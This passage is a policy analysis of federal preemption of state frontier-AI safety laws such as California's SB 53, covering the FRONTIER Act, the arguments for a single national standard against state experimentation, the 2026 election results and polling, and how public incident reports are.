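*Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that two technology trade associations supported the draft, while the consumer group Public Citizen and the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, opposed its preemption clause. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that the industry would "weaponize such a provision in court" (*White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, Broadband Breakfast, 2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft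 the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but judged that, as written, it would do more harm than good because of its preemption clause.

In the July bill, the sponsors narrowed the clause after seven weeks of feedback, according to a Trahan press release copied by Capitol Releases. The new version covered fewer subjects, but the sponsors' summary mentions no expiry date for it. Because the clause bans "new substantive obligations", California could argue that SB 53's duties aren't new and should survive. However, the sponsors' summary names SB 53 as a target, along with the New York and Illinois laws. A court would have to decide, and meanwhile developers wouldn't know which duties still applied.

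Besides letting stricter state laws survive, Trahan's rewrite, outlined in November, would expand incident reporting and add disclosure duties for AI systems that help build new models, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

Someone would still have to decide which state laws are "more protective", as Broadband Breakfast points out. If California made developers report incidents within 24 hours but kept its narrow list of reportable events, its law would be stricter than the FRONTIER Act on timing but weaker on coverage. A judge comparing the laws provision by provision might keep the 24-hour deadline for the events on California's list, while one comparing them as a whole might throw out both the deadline and the list. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, also lets stricter state laws survive, and federal rules define what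 "more stringent" means. Congress could avoid many lawsuits by including a similar definition.

### The case for one standard and the case for experiment

Supporters of preemption say that conflicting state laws would slow American companies. Representative Erin Houchin warned of "falling behind China through a patchwork of fifty different state laws", according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimates that preempting state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast notes that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions.

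The objection that state rules are inconsistent is weak for frontier disclosure. CCIA counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, but most did not regulate catastrophic risk. The California and New York statutes require very similar frameworks and model reports, and their main duties fall on large frontier developers. Matt Schruers, CCIA's president, worries that inconsistent rules will burden smaller businesses, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. However, a small business has no duties under these statutes unless it trains a frontier model.

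There are better reasons for a national standard. A dangerous model can harm people in every state, and one federal office could see all the reports and hire specialists whom several state offices would otherwise compete for. State laws also raise a problem of consent, because people in Texas cannot vote for California's legislators, yet SB 53 influences what every major developer tells the public. That seems a minor problem while the law mostly gives Texans free information, but it would become more serious if California started ordering companies to shut models down.

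Congress hasn't acted, which is the first argument for letting states experiment. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's legislature, calls the states "laboratories of democracy", Keith reports. His bill, HB 286, combined SB 53's computing and revenue thresholds with a new child-protection plan for large chatbots. It passed a committee without dissent in 2026 but died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", so other states lost the chance to see how the combination worked.

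One state's experiment can also spread to others. In 2002, California passed the first US law requiring companies to tell people about data breaches, and by 2018 every state had one. Congress never passed a general federal version, so companies still deal with 50 sets of rules. But people would probably have waited much longer for this protection if a federal freeze on state laws had stopped California from going first.

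Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections in federal law. Companies could then follow one national law in practice, and states would have less reason to add their own. Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, but he opposes freezing state laws even for a few years. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said. The Hugging Face attack supports his point, because it exposed a serious gap in SB 53 within seven months of the law taking effect. Butler's approach makes the most sense for frontier disclosure, because states could fix a gap like that while Congress was still debating.

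### What voters said in 2026

The November elections gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House, to the Republicans' 173. Lau and colleagues write that voters "appear to have handed lawmakers a mandate to address AI policy", citing an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress.

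That answer covers two subjects, so someone worried about an electricity bill and someone worried about a model escaping its developer could both have chosen it. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, so concern about electricity bills was certainly common. The wording doesn't show what either person wanted Congress to do.

Hendrix reports that in an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey earlier in the year, 65% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans. This is good evidence that people in both parties want more regulation. But it doesn't show whether they favour a statute, a regulator or more lawsuits, or whether they want a national standard or stricter state laws.

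Four months after the White House attacked his AI safety bill, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. Sponsoring the bill clearly didn't ruin his standing with Republican voters, though they may have chosen him for other reasons.

The elections may matter more for who holds office. Democrats won full control of six more state governments, so more states may pass frontier AI laws before Congress decides whether to override them. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, won a seat in the US House. According to Crowell & Moring, he now wants federal transparency duties, independently verified safety standards and fines for violating them.

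### What the public can read

Voters can judge a disclosure law only if they learn something from it. New York and California both exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, and California's yearly summaries will contain only anonymised, aggregated information.

There are good security reasons for some of this secrecy. A report might describe a flaw that attackers can still exploit, name a victim whose systems remain exposed or reveal how a developer monitors its models. Companies may also report more candidly if their reports stay confidential.

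However, secrecy protects officials as well as developers. When California's Office of Emergency Services said in August that the Hugging Face attack didn't meet the reporting threshold, outsiders could dispute the decision because OpenAI and Hugging Face had already published accounts of the attack. If a developer reports an incident that nobody else knows about and the office does nothing, voters can't object.

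If California publishes only a yearly total of, say, six incident reports, readers won't know whether one company filed them all or whether any was serious. Aviation has a better system for near misses. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots and others, and it publishes many of them without names. But the same method might leave little to publish about AI, because one of perhaps 15 developers is much easier to identify than one pilot among thousands.

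The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to publish redacted versions of their verifiers' reports, giving the public more to read. If the US attorney general or a participating state attorney general considered a redaction excessive, they could ask the Under Secretary of Commerce to review it within 30 days. Journalists and researchers would have no right to request a review, and the copies in government files would be exempt from public-records requests.

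Delayed publication could address many of the security objections. Software security researchers often give a company about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish the details. A state could similarly name the developer and the type of incident within weeks, then release the technical details after the developer fixes the problem. Neither California nor New York requires this.
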